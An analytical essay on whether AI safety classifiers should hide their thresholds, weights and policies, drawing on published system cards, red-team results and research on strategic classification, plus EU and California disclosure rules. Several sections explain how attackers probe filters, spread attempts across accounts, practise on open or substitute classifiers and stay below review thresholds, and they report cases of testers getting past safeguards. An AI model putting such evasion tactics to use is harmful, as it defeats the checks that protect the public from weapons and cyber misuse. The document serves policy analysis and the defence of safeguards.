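| Written policy | The rules on what counts as harmful | The general subject, but not the wording |
| Categories | The kinds of harm the filter covers | Often the category, if the refusal names it |
| Threshold | The score at which the system acts | Which side of it a request fell on |
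| Response to a hit | A block, a warning, a weaker model, a review or a ban | Blocks, warnings and labelled changes of model, but not a silent review |

Some operators publish much of this themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, lists the subjects that trigger a change of model: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building large language models. When a classifier flags a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer labelled with the name of a less capable model. Customers who connect their own software receive a stop reason instead, unless they have set up a replacement model. Users can also tell from the replacement whether a request was flagged for cybersecurity, because Opus 4.8 takes over those requests and Opus 5 takes over the others.

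The trained classifier, the threshold and the exact wording of the policy stay hidden. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a filter's behaviour from its decisions alone, but not the threshold's numerical value. They learn least about what happens after those decisions, because a user whose conversation goes to a human reviewer sees no sign of it unless the operator restricts the account.

### Missed harm and false alarms

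Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests, misses five, and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about one in 54 flagged requests is harmful.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width.

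| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 or 100 | 0 or 1 | 50,000 |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Higher | 82 | 18 | 500 |

Hiding the threshold changes none of these figures. The false alarms come from people who aren't trying to beat the filter, so they would send the same requests even if they knew the threshold. Some people sending harmful requests would adapt if they knew more, which would lower the detection rate below 95%. Secrecy can, at most, directly slow that fall. Improving both columns at once requires a better classifier.

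OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, shows a similar trade-off. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the model on biology requests with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. The two models differed in more than a threshold, but the gain in detection still came with almost five times as many false alarms.

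### How deployed filters are built

Checking every message with a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers first run a check that needs little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures. That method rejected most of each picture with a quick test and used most of its computation on the rest.

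*ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a two-stage safeguard against biological weapons. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the message with a written list of threats and decides whether the user may see the message. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, the classifier caught 96%, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. A wrong flag mostly wastes computing time, because it only sends the message to the reasoning model.

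Mistakes at the second stage affect users. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked and was right about 65% of the content it flagged. OpenAI prioritised catching dangerous uses and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe ones.

In 2026 OpenAI added a third kind of check with GPT-5.6. Activation classifiers monitor the numbers inside the model while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the software stops sending text to the user until a separate check has finished. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives the share of harmful cases that the combined system caught on a difficult test set:

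| Subject | Caught from the request | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The second check helps less than it would if the two checks made their mistakes independently. In that case, only 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases would escape both, assuming the figures in each row cover the same conversations. The actual shares were 5.2% and 19.4%, so the checks evidently tend to miss the same cases, perhaps because a request that looks innocent often gets an answer that looks innocent too. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike.

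Anthropic has published a more detailed design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes filters trained from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what to allow and block. The researchers compared four versions. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted a serious failure when one method of attack produced detailed answers to at least six.

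| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious failures | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
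| Activation check first, classifier second | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations, which costs almost nothing to calculate. In a month-long trial on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score for those cases was

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

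Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would get the second check and 500 would be refused. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computation.

The improvement is real, but smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. Their own version of the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the new system refuses about a third less often. It refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate versions. The single serious failure is also weak evidence that the new system fails less often than the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, the testers would have found 3.7 failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system needs less computation is much stronger.

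### What developers withhold, and their reasons

Both companies have published how their filters fit together, what they cost and how often they fail. Anthropic has also published the weights in the scoring formula. Both keep the trained classifiers private. OpenAI also withholds an internal Safeguards Report, which it says contains details "potentially useful to attackers". Its 2025 report on ChatGPT agent omits specific attacks that testers had used to plant instructions in web pages, to avoid providing "a roadmap for future attackers".

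OpenAI has another reason for withholding its three detailed scenarios of biological attack. It calls them information hazards, meaning information that could itself help someone do harm. A policy precise enough to distinguish a dangerous laboratory step from a routine one may have to describe the dangerous step. Kerckhoffs's principle is not an argument against keeping that description confidential, because the operator is protecting the knowledge in the policy, whether or not anyone wants to evade the filter.

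Anthropic went furthest towards secrecy in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that restricted help with building advanced language models without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguard visible. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one could cover a narrower range of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

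The best argument that secrecy indirectly reduces false alarms is that attackers can use visible decisions as feedback. To stay safe, the operator may then have to block more requests that resemble the truly harmful ones. In a statement reposted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visibility would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

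The rise in false alarms may not have lasted. By September 2026, Anthropic listed this safeguard as one of its three with the lowest false-alarm rates, along with the safeguards for biology and for attempts to copy the model. It gave no figures, so the rate may still be higher than when the safeguard was invisible.

A filter that visibly blocks requests reveals its decision every time, even if its threshold is secret. Hiding the decision, so that the filter gives no sign of having acted, reduces the information released with each answer, as coarser rounding does.

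### Refusals as a cost to the attacker

The argument for confidentiality in the first section was that it forces attackers to probe in view of the operator. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give a way to count the cost. They point out that researchers usually count all of an attacker's queries equally, although a harmless holiday photograph costs an attacker almost nothing to upload, while a picture that the filter flags can cost them the account. They propose this measure:

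cost = (all queries × cost per query) + (flagged queries × cost per flag)

They then counted the flags that existing attacks on image classifiers would have raised. In every case, the filter would have flagged at least half of the queries. One attack, HopSkipJump, typically used 1,752 queries, of which 953 would have been flagged. If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs $1, the queries cost less than $2 in total and the flags cost $953.

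Attackers can trigger fewer flags when they have a reason to. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks and reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned attacks needed more harmless-looking queries, between two and three times as many for one attack and at least 350 times as many for another. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, flags fell from 172 to 79 for a typical picture, though even 79 flags from one account ought to attract attention.

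The study shows that probing is conspicuous, but not how much secrecy adds, because all the attackers saw the same decisions and none had inside information for comparison. The cost formula suggests measuring how many extra flags secrecy causes. If hiding part of a filter causes an attacker F extra flags, the secrecy is worth roughly F times the cost of a flag. If the operator closes an account after five flags and a new account costs $20, each flag costs $4, and a secret that causes 50 extra flags costs the attacker ten accounts, or $200. If the operator never closes accounts, the same 50 flags cost a few cents, and the secret is worth almost nothing.

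Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It charges only in the three categories with the fewest false alarms, because honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay.

### Testers who know the secrets

OpenAI's tests come closest to showing how much confidential information helps an attacker. Its internal testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and OpenAI reports that this made weaknesses easier to find than outside access would have. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 hours on a standard graphics chip, so an outsider would presumably need more than that to find the same weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say how much more, or how much of the advantage came from the policies rather than the reasoning.

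Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live decisions. Real attackers would have none of this information. According to OpenAI, the institute found ways past the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and these worked across many requests. OpenAI then worked on fixing the specific problems, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

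Supporters of secrecy could argue that outsiders without this access would have needed much longer. Critics could reply that Kerckhoffs warned against exactly this kind of safeguard, which fails within hours once people know its rules. Both may be right, but without a comparison to an equally skilled group working from an ordinary account, we can't tell whether secrecy would have delayed outsiders by a day or a year.

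The same comparison would be useful for GPT-6 Astra, where testing had the opposite result. Four private companies received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious problem. The testers, model and criteria differed, so the two results don't measure progress precisely. But a safeguard needs less secrecy if it can withstand people who see its internal decisions.

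### Many accounts, practice filters and leaks

Secrecy helps only if attackers have to learn about the filter by using it, through accounts they would mind losing. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that an attacker can buy more accounts. OpenAI has measures to stop one person from using several accounts. It also lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the whole company. Identity checks make a lost account harder to replace, and OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some of their more sensitive services for users they have vetted.

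Attackers can also practise on classifiers they run themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety classifier that anyone can download, which returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a category of harm. An attacker can make as many failed attempts on it as they like without an operator seeing them. OpenAI describes the second stage of its own filter as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released publicly.

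A substitute filter is useful for practice only if it makes mistakes similar to the real filter's. The similarity varies a great deal. Adversarial images that Hu and colleagues prepared on other models worked far more often on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.7. A check on the main model's activations is harder to imitate. OpenAI trains a separate one for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so an outsider would need the private model itself to build a faithful copy.

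Confidential details can also leak, and careful testing makes leaks more likely. Those who knew some of the hidden details for GPT-5.6 included OpenAI's staff, a government institute and four private companies. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on changes to its biology rules. Operators need this advice, and auditors may need similar access, but each additional reader of a confidential policy could disclose it. An attacker who obtains the policy can then pass it on to many others.

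### Hiding the threshold and hiding the classifier

If the classifier is already secret, keeping its threshold secret adds almost no protection, because an attacker who can't score their own requests has little use for the threshold.

An attacker who has the classifier may be able to find the threshold without querying the service. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An attacker with a copy of such a classifier could run it on WildChat and find the score that 0.1% of conversations exceed. Publishing that rule did no harm, because outsiders don't have the classifier they would need to calculate the threshold.

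Keeping the classifier itself private helps much more than keeping its preprocessing and output quantisation secret, because an attacker without an exact copy has to test at least some attempts on the real service. The operator can monitor those attempts, even if outsiders gradually learn how the classifier behaves.

A safety classifier still makes a poor secret by Carlini and colleagues' criteria, because it is slow to replace. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company took about two weeks to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

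Rewriting the policy takes at least as long. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules, collecting expert comments, producing new training data and retraining. The aim was to reduce false alarms, and the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Replacing a leaked policy would presumably need the same steps. The new policy would also have to forbid the same weapons, so much of what an attacker had learned from the old one would still be true.

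An operator can change a threshold in seconds, but in the example of a million requests, doing so would cut catches from 95 to 82 or raise false alarms from 5,000 to 50,000.

Anthropic's "safety margin" uses the threshold without relying on secrecy. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is likely to reach only those requests and not the dangerous ones. The margin works just as well when attackers know about it, and Anthropic has published a diagram of it. The drawback is that honest users have more of their requests refused.

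### Monitoring, rate limits and retraining

A filter gets weaker as attackers learn about it, whether or not it is secret, and the operator has to replace it before they learn too much. Rate limits slow attackers down. If an attack takes 20,000 attempts and each account can make 100 a day, someone with ten accounts needs 20 days, which is longer than Anthropic took to train its new classifier, but someone with 100 accounts needs only two days. The one serious failure in the latest system tested by Cunningham and colleagues took 30 hours to find, so retraining alone would often come too late.

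Monitoring can cover the gap, because most serious misuse takes more than one request. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help over weeks or months. Suppose an attacker has learned enough to reduce the chance of detection from 95% to 20%. If each request carries that chance independently, 20 harmful requests will raise at least one flag with probability

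1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%

The calculation fails if the attacker has a method that works every time, so developers worry most about methods that work across many requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both check each message as it arrives and look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

A single flag is weak evidence against a user. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests has a 99.3% chance of being flagged at least once. At 0.05%, the chance is still 39%. Operators therefore have to consider the number and subject of an account's flags, and an accurate classifier makes that much easier. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is a coarse tool that will sometimes catch people doing valuable defensive work.

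The number of flags that triggers a review is probably the best thing for an operator to keep secret. If attackers knew it was ten, they could stop at nine and open a new account. They can't easily find it by experiment, because they don't see the review and they lose an account with each ban. The operator can also lower the number from ten to eight without refusing any more requests, although reviewers will have more work.

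Even this secret is optional. An operator could announce that a person will read one flagged conversation in ten, chosen at random. An attacker with 20 flagged conversations then has an 88% chance of having at least one read, and knowing the rule doesn't tell them which ones will be chosen.

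## What hiding a filter's rules costs users, auditors and regulators

Keeping a rule secret also withholds information from people who mean no harm. If a filter blocks a harmless request, the user may not know how to reword it, and an outside auditor can't easily tell how often that happens. Researchers have studied the harm to users mostly in lending and hiring, where they found that hiding a rule can make the operator's own decisions less accurate.

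### People who adapt to a rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people change what they submit in order to pass. A borrower may open a second credit card to raise their credit score, even though it doesn't make them more likely to repay. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, a firm publishes its rule first. Each person then makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, or no change if acceptance isn't worth the effort. The firm expects these changes in advance, so it sets a stricter rule.

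Hardt and colleagues assumed a public rule because a secret one may leak, and outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens while outsiders still know the rule only imperfectly. They mention the German credit score SCHUFA, which campaigners tried to reverse-engineer from data that members of the public donated. People still responded to the score, but they had to guess how it worked because it was secret.

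Let f be the firm's rule and f̂ the users' guess at it. The firm misjudges a share err(f, f̂) of people when they adapt to the guess, and a share err(f, f) when they know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues define the difference as the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

### How a small misjudgement grows

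Suppose a firm's applicants have whole-number scores from 0 to 100, all equally common, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming better qualified, so the firm sets its threshold at 70. If the threshold is public, applicants who score from 60 to 69 raise their scores to 70, and nobody below 60 can reach 70, so all the qualified applicants pass and no one else does.

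Now suppose the threshold is secret and everyone believes it is 68. Applicants with scores from 58 to 67 raise them to 68 and fail. Those with 68 or 69 think they have passed, so they leave their scores alone and fail too. The belief is wrong about only two scores, 68 and 69, but it causes every qualified applicant from 60 to 69 to be rejected. The price of opacity is 10/101, or about ten percentage points.

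If everyone believes the threshold is 72, applicants from 62 to 71 raise their scores to 72 and pass, although those with 70 or 71 did not need to. Only those with 60 or 61 fail, because they cannot reach 72. The resulting loss is 2/101, or about two percentage points.

Guessing too low therefore does far more damage than guessing slightly too high. Believing the threshold is 69 makes all ten groups fail, which is as bad as believing it is 80. In one of their single-score simulations, Ghalme and colleagues found a price of opacity of about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and zero in the other half, as expected if half of the guesses were slightly low.

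The firm could reduce the damage if it knew what applicants believed about its rule. Since everyone is aiming for 68, it could lower its threshold to 68 and make two mistakes instead of ten, wrongly accepting people with 58 or 59. But a firm that hides its rule usually doesn't know what applicants believe, so it can't predict how they will respond.

### When opacity hurts and when it helps

If the rule stays the same, keeping it secret can only turn acceptances into rejections, because anyone who can pass with acceptable effort does so when they know the rule. Let E be the share of all people who are rejected only because the rule is secret, made up of a share a who are qualified and a share b who are not. Rejecting the qualified people adds errors and rejecting the others removes them, so the price of opacity, meaning the change in the error rate, is a − b, or E − 2b.

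Everyone in b is a person whom the public rule would have accepted by mistake, so b can't exceed err(f, f). This gives the main condition that Ghalme and colleagues prove, which is that the price is positive whenever

E > 2 × err(f, f)

In the example, the public rule makes no mistakes, so any change that secrecy causes is a change for the worse.

Opacity can help when the public rule is too lenient. If the firm had set its threshold at 63, publishing it would have let in seven unqualified groups, from 53 to 59. If applicants instead believed the threshold was 62, everyone from 53 to 62 would fail. The firm would wrongly reject three groups, from 60 to 62, so the price of opacity would be 3 − 7 = −4 groups. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price in a simulation that drew scores from two overlapping bell curves, and it stayed negative however many examples the users saw.

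Their largest experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six details, such as their available credit and how much of their card limit they used. Each applicant guessed the classifier's rule from a sample of its decisions about other people. With small samples, the classifier was about nine percentage points less accurate than with a public rule, and it was still about four points less accurate when each applicant had 4,096 examples.

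With small samples, the secret rule also rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed a public one. Since about half of all requests counted as qualified, these rejections alone should have lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. Accuracy fell by only nine points overall, so secrecy must also have stopped many unqualified applicants. The figures depend on simulated behaviour, and "qualified" meant that the applicant had a good risk grade from Prosper, not that the borrower repaid the loan.

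Ghalme and colleagues also let applicants learn about the classifier only from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the classifier's rule wrongly. She changed her application to suit that guess, and the classifier rejected it. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to people with few or unrepresentative contacts.

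### Telling people part of the rule

A firm can also disclose part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who have some idea of which rules are likely, and a firm that can truthfully rule some of them out. People make more effort when they think they are more likely to succeed, so the firm can influence their effort by choosing what to rule out.

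Partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or full secrecy, as in this example adapted from one of their proofs. Suppose again that 60 is the qualifying score, but the firm's threshold is 68. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points for a certain pass, up to 8 points for an 80% chance of passing, and so on. They initially think the threshold has a 60% chance of being 68, a 15% chance of being 90 and a 25% chance of being 95.

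- If the firm says nothing, applicants will climb six points to reach 68, so those with 60 or 61 wrongly fail.
- If it publishes the threshold, they will climb ten points, so those with 58 or 59 wrongly pass.
- If it says only that the threshold isn't 95, the chance of 68 rises to 0.60/0.75, or 80%. Applicants will climb eight points, and exactly the qualified pass.

The firm can find this balance only if it knows what people believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best partial disclosure is computationally hard in general, but they give a fast method for when people consider every candidate rule equally likely.

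Some of the gain can come from misleading people. In another of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people with 1.9 or more are qualified, and the threshold is 2. Publishing the threshold gives 55% accuracy. If people instead think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, accuracy rises to 100%. But everyone between 0.9 and 1.8, 45% of the population, works to reach 1.8 and is still rejected.

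Cohen and colleagues also find that full disclosure always produces the fewest wrongful rejections when a rule compares a single score with a threshold at or above the qualifying score. Under these rules, disclosing nothing never lets through more unqualified people than full disclosure does, and sometimes lets through fewer. An operator's choice therefore depends on which mistake it considers worse.

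*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers a regulator that limits how vague a firm may be. The firm announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and cautious users change their details only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. In a test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% when the rule was fully public, 94.5% when the firm announced two possible rules, and 99.2% when it announced three.

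Hiding only the threshold does much less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this has the same effect as making changes harder for users, and that it can't raise the best achievable accuracy. The firm also has to plan for vagueness when it trains its rule. On American employment data, when the firm trained its rule and chose the set of possibilities to disclose together, accuracy rose with the permitted vagueness and then levelled off. When it trained a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. For any given rule, a larger set of possibilities can only increase the effort that qualified people need to be sure of passing.

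The benefit of hiding a fixed rule also wears off. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated people sharing the decisions they had received, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit-card fraud data, a hidden rule initially did at least as well as the best public alternative, a pair of published rules from which the firm picked one at random for each decision. The hidden rule lost its advantage within 100 reports. Sharing decisions did not weaken the pair in this way, because no number of reports can reveal the next random choice. On three datasets, such pairs were up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single public rule, although the gain disappeared when it was very easy or very hard for people to change their data.

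Changing a hidden rule often can also be a problem, because people may adapt to an old version. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the mistakes a firm makes while learning by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is ten for γ = 0.9. In other cases, the limit is the number of different inputs that people could alter to look the same. Both are worst-case limits for rules without randomness, so a typical firm may make far fewer extra mistakes.

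### How far a safety filter resembles a lender

In a safety filter, the "qualified" applicants correspond to people with harmless requests, and passing corresponds to getting an answer. The threshold of 70 in the first example resembles the safety margin that Anthropic builds into its classifiers. Qualified applicants needed only some effort to clear the threshold, because they knew how. A nurse whose question about overdoses falls inside a filter's margin can reword it successfully only if she has some idea of what triggered the filter.

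The price of opacity counts all mistakes equally, which is a poor assumption for a filter. The service in the previous section receives a million requests and wrongly flags about 5,000. Suppose that publishing more about its filter would let half of those users reword their requests and get an answer, but would also let through 20 more harmful requests. Publication would remove 2,500 mistakes and add 20, so the price of opacity is strongly positive. But the operator should still keep the rule secret if one missed harmful request does more than 125 times as much harm as one wrongful block, which is plausible for requests about biological weapons but unlikely for swearing.

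The examples also assume that everyone can change their score by the same amount. If unqualified applicants could gain 30 points instead of 10, those with 40 could reach 70, and no threshold would separate them from qualified applicants. Attackers often have more patience and better tools than honest users, so publishing a strict rule may work less well for a filter than for a lender.

Finally, the lender judges each application once, while a chatbot's user can try again within seconds. Retrying lets people correct bad guesses, so secrecy does less harm to honest users but also gives less protection against attackers. It probably helps attackers more, because an honest user with a passing question is more likely to give up after two refusals than an attacker with a plan. Retrying also makes choosing randomly between two filters less effective. If the operator picks one for each attempt with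 equal odds, a request that only one of them would block has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### Degrees of disclosure

An operator can disclose some parts of a filter and not others, or disclose them only to certain people.

| What the operator discloses | What honest users and outsiders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text, to everyone | Users know what to avoid and can dispute a refusal | The wording of the boundary and, if the text is detailed, perhaps dangerous knowledge |
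| Error rates, to everyone | Customers can compare filters and see whether they improve | A hint about which subjects the filter covers worst |
| Threshold, to everyone | Very little without the classifier's scores | Very little without the classifier |
| Classifier's weights, to everyone | Anyone can test the filter on their own examples | Unlimited practice that the operator can't see |
| Any of these, to auditors or authorities in confidence | Independent checks on the operator's claims, but no help with rewording | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |

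Error rates seem the safest part to publish, because an attacker who knows that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests still doesn't know which requests make up the other 5%. A breakdown by subject, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, reveals more, but it is also the information customers in those fields most need.

Auditors can estimate some error rates without the operator's help. To measure a false-alarm rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, they need about 19,000 harmless requests if the rate is 0.5%, and about 192,000 if it is 0.05%. To measure how much harm the filter misses, they would have to send harmful requests, and they could lose their accounts for doing so. If a safeguard acts without any visible sign, as the one in Claude Fable 5 did at first, auditors can't count its decisions.

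Confidential access solves these problems for the auditor but doesn't help the nurse. Even if an authority confirms that the filter wrongly blocks one medical question in 200, she still won't know how to phrase her question so that it gets through.

### What European and Californian rules require

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs call the code voluntary. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

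Companies that sign the code must write a framework for managing "systemic risks", the code's term for the most serious risks. The framework must describe, at a high level, their safeguards and those they would add at each level of risk. Companies must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. The code preserves the confidentiality that EU law requires, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the office.

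Under the code, companies disclose less about their safeguards to the public than to an authority that must keep the information confidential. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. The code also addresses overblocking by encouraging developers to find methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work.

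California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies more on publication. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025). They must publish a framework that describes how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risks and how they use outsiders to assess whether those safeguards work. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

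The act lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and justify its removal, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but the act doesn't require developers to send the unredacted framework to the state. It does require the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and it exempts those summaries from the state's public-records law.

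A developer could probably use these grounds to withhold a detailed weapons policy or a filter's weights. They would not excuse materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, which the act bans separately. The act's "thresholds" are the levels of capability at which a model could become dangerous, not the score at which a filter blocks a request.

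Neither text requires developers to publish how often their filters block harmless requests. Both focus on extreme harm, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but not to explain or reconsider a refusal. The laws therefore help regulators, and in California the public, more than they help a user whose request was wrongly blocked.

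### Openly released classifiers

Some developers have gone much further than either text calls for by releasing whole safety classifiers, such as HaloGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A hospital can run such a classifier on its own past messages, count the false alarms and choose a threshold before deploying it. Researchers don't need permission to check whether it flags one dialect more often than another.

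A developer can't recall an open classifier once people have copied it, even if attackers are practising on their copies. A company that builds a product on the classifier can retrain it or add private checks, but then tests of the public version no longer show exactly how the product behaves.

A company can keep its policy private even when the classifier's weights are public. Gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, judges text against a written policy that its user supplies. But a sensible policy, unlike a random key, is fairly easy to guess. An attacker could write ten plausible policies and keep only the requests that pass all of them, as the cautious applicants in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model do. Secrecy would still help somewhat if it forced the attacker to settle for a vaguer request and a less useful answer.

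### Gaming and accountability

The main argument for secrecy is that people will game a rule they know by changing only the features it measures. How much this helps them depends on the rule. If a filter blocks a list of words, publishing the list shows people which words to misspell. A policy that forbids instructions for growing a dangerous virus is harder to game, because anyone who complies with it doesn't get the instructions. The danger comes from cases where the classifier enforcing a policy departs from it, so publishing the policy's general terms is safer than publishing a list of the classifier's mistakes.

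The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg similarly argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game an algorithm in fewer situations than its defenders suggest, even after substantial disclosure. They think the risk depends on how closely the algorithm's criteria match what the decision-maker cares about. On this view, an operator who says that disclosure would ruin a rule may be admitting that the rule measures the wrong thing. This is a fair criticism of a crude credit score, but less so of a safety classifier, which has to judge intent from a few lines of text and will have exploitable gaps however carefully its operator designs it.

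Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argue in *The Scored Society* (2014) that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on them. If only the operator knows a filter's rules, only the operator can judge whether they work, and it has a stake in the answer. California's legislature raised a related concern in SB 53, stating that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public. The California State Senate's press release presents the law as requiring all companies to do what the better ones had voluntarily committed to do.

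When people adapt to an algorithm, publishing it often benefits the firm but not necessarily the users, according to work by Wang and colleagues cited in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing drivers. A public rule can leave everyone spending effort to meet it, as happened to the applicants who had to reach 70.

The two arguments often concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. An attacker wants to know which harmful requests the classifier misses. A wrongly blocked user wants to know which rule applied and how to ask for something permitted, and a regulator wants to know how often the filter fails and whom its failures harm. An operator can answer the user and the regulator without publishing a list of the classifier's weaknesses. A refusal message could name the subject, give an example of an acceptable question and offer a review by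 someone who knows the full policy. Attackers would learn something from the example, but they already know that the filter refused them.
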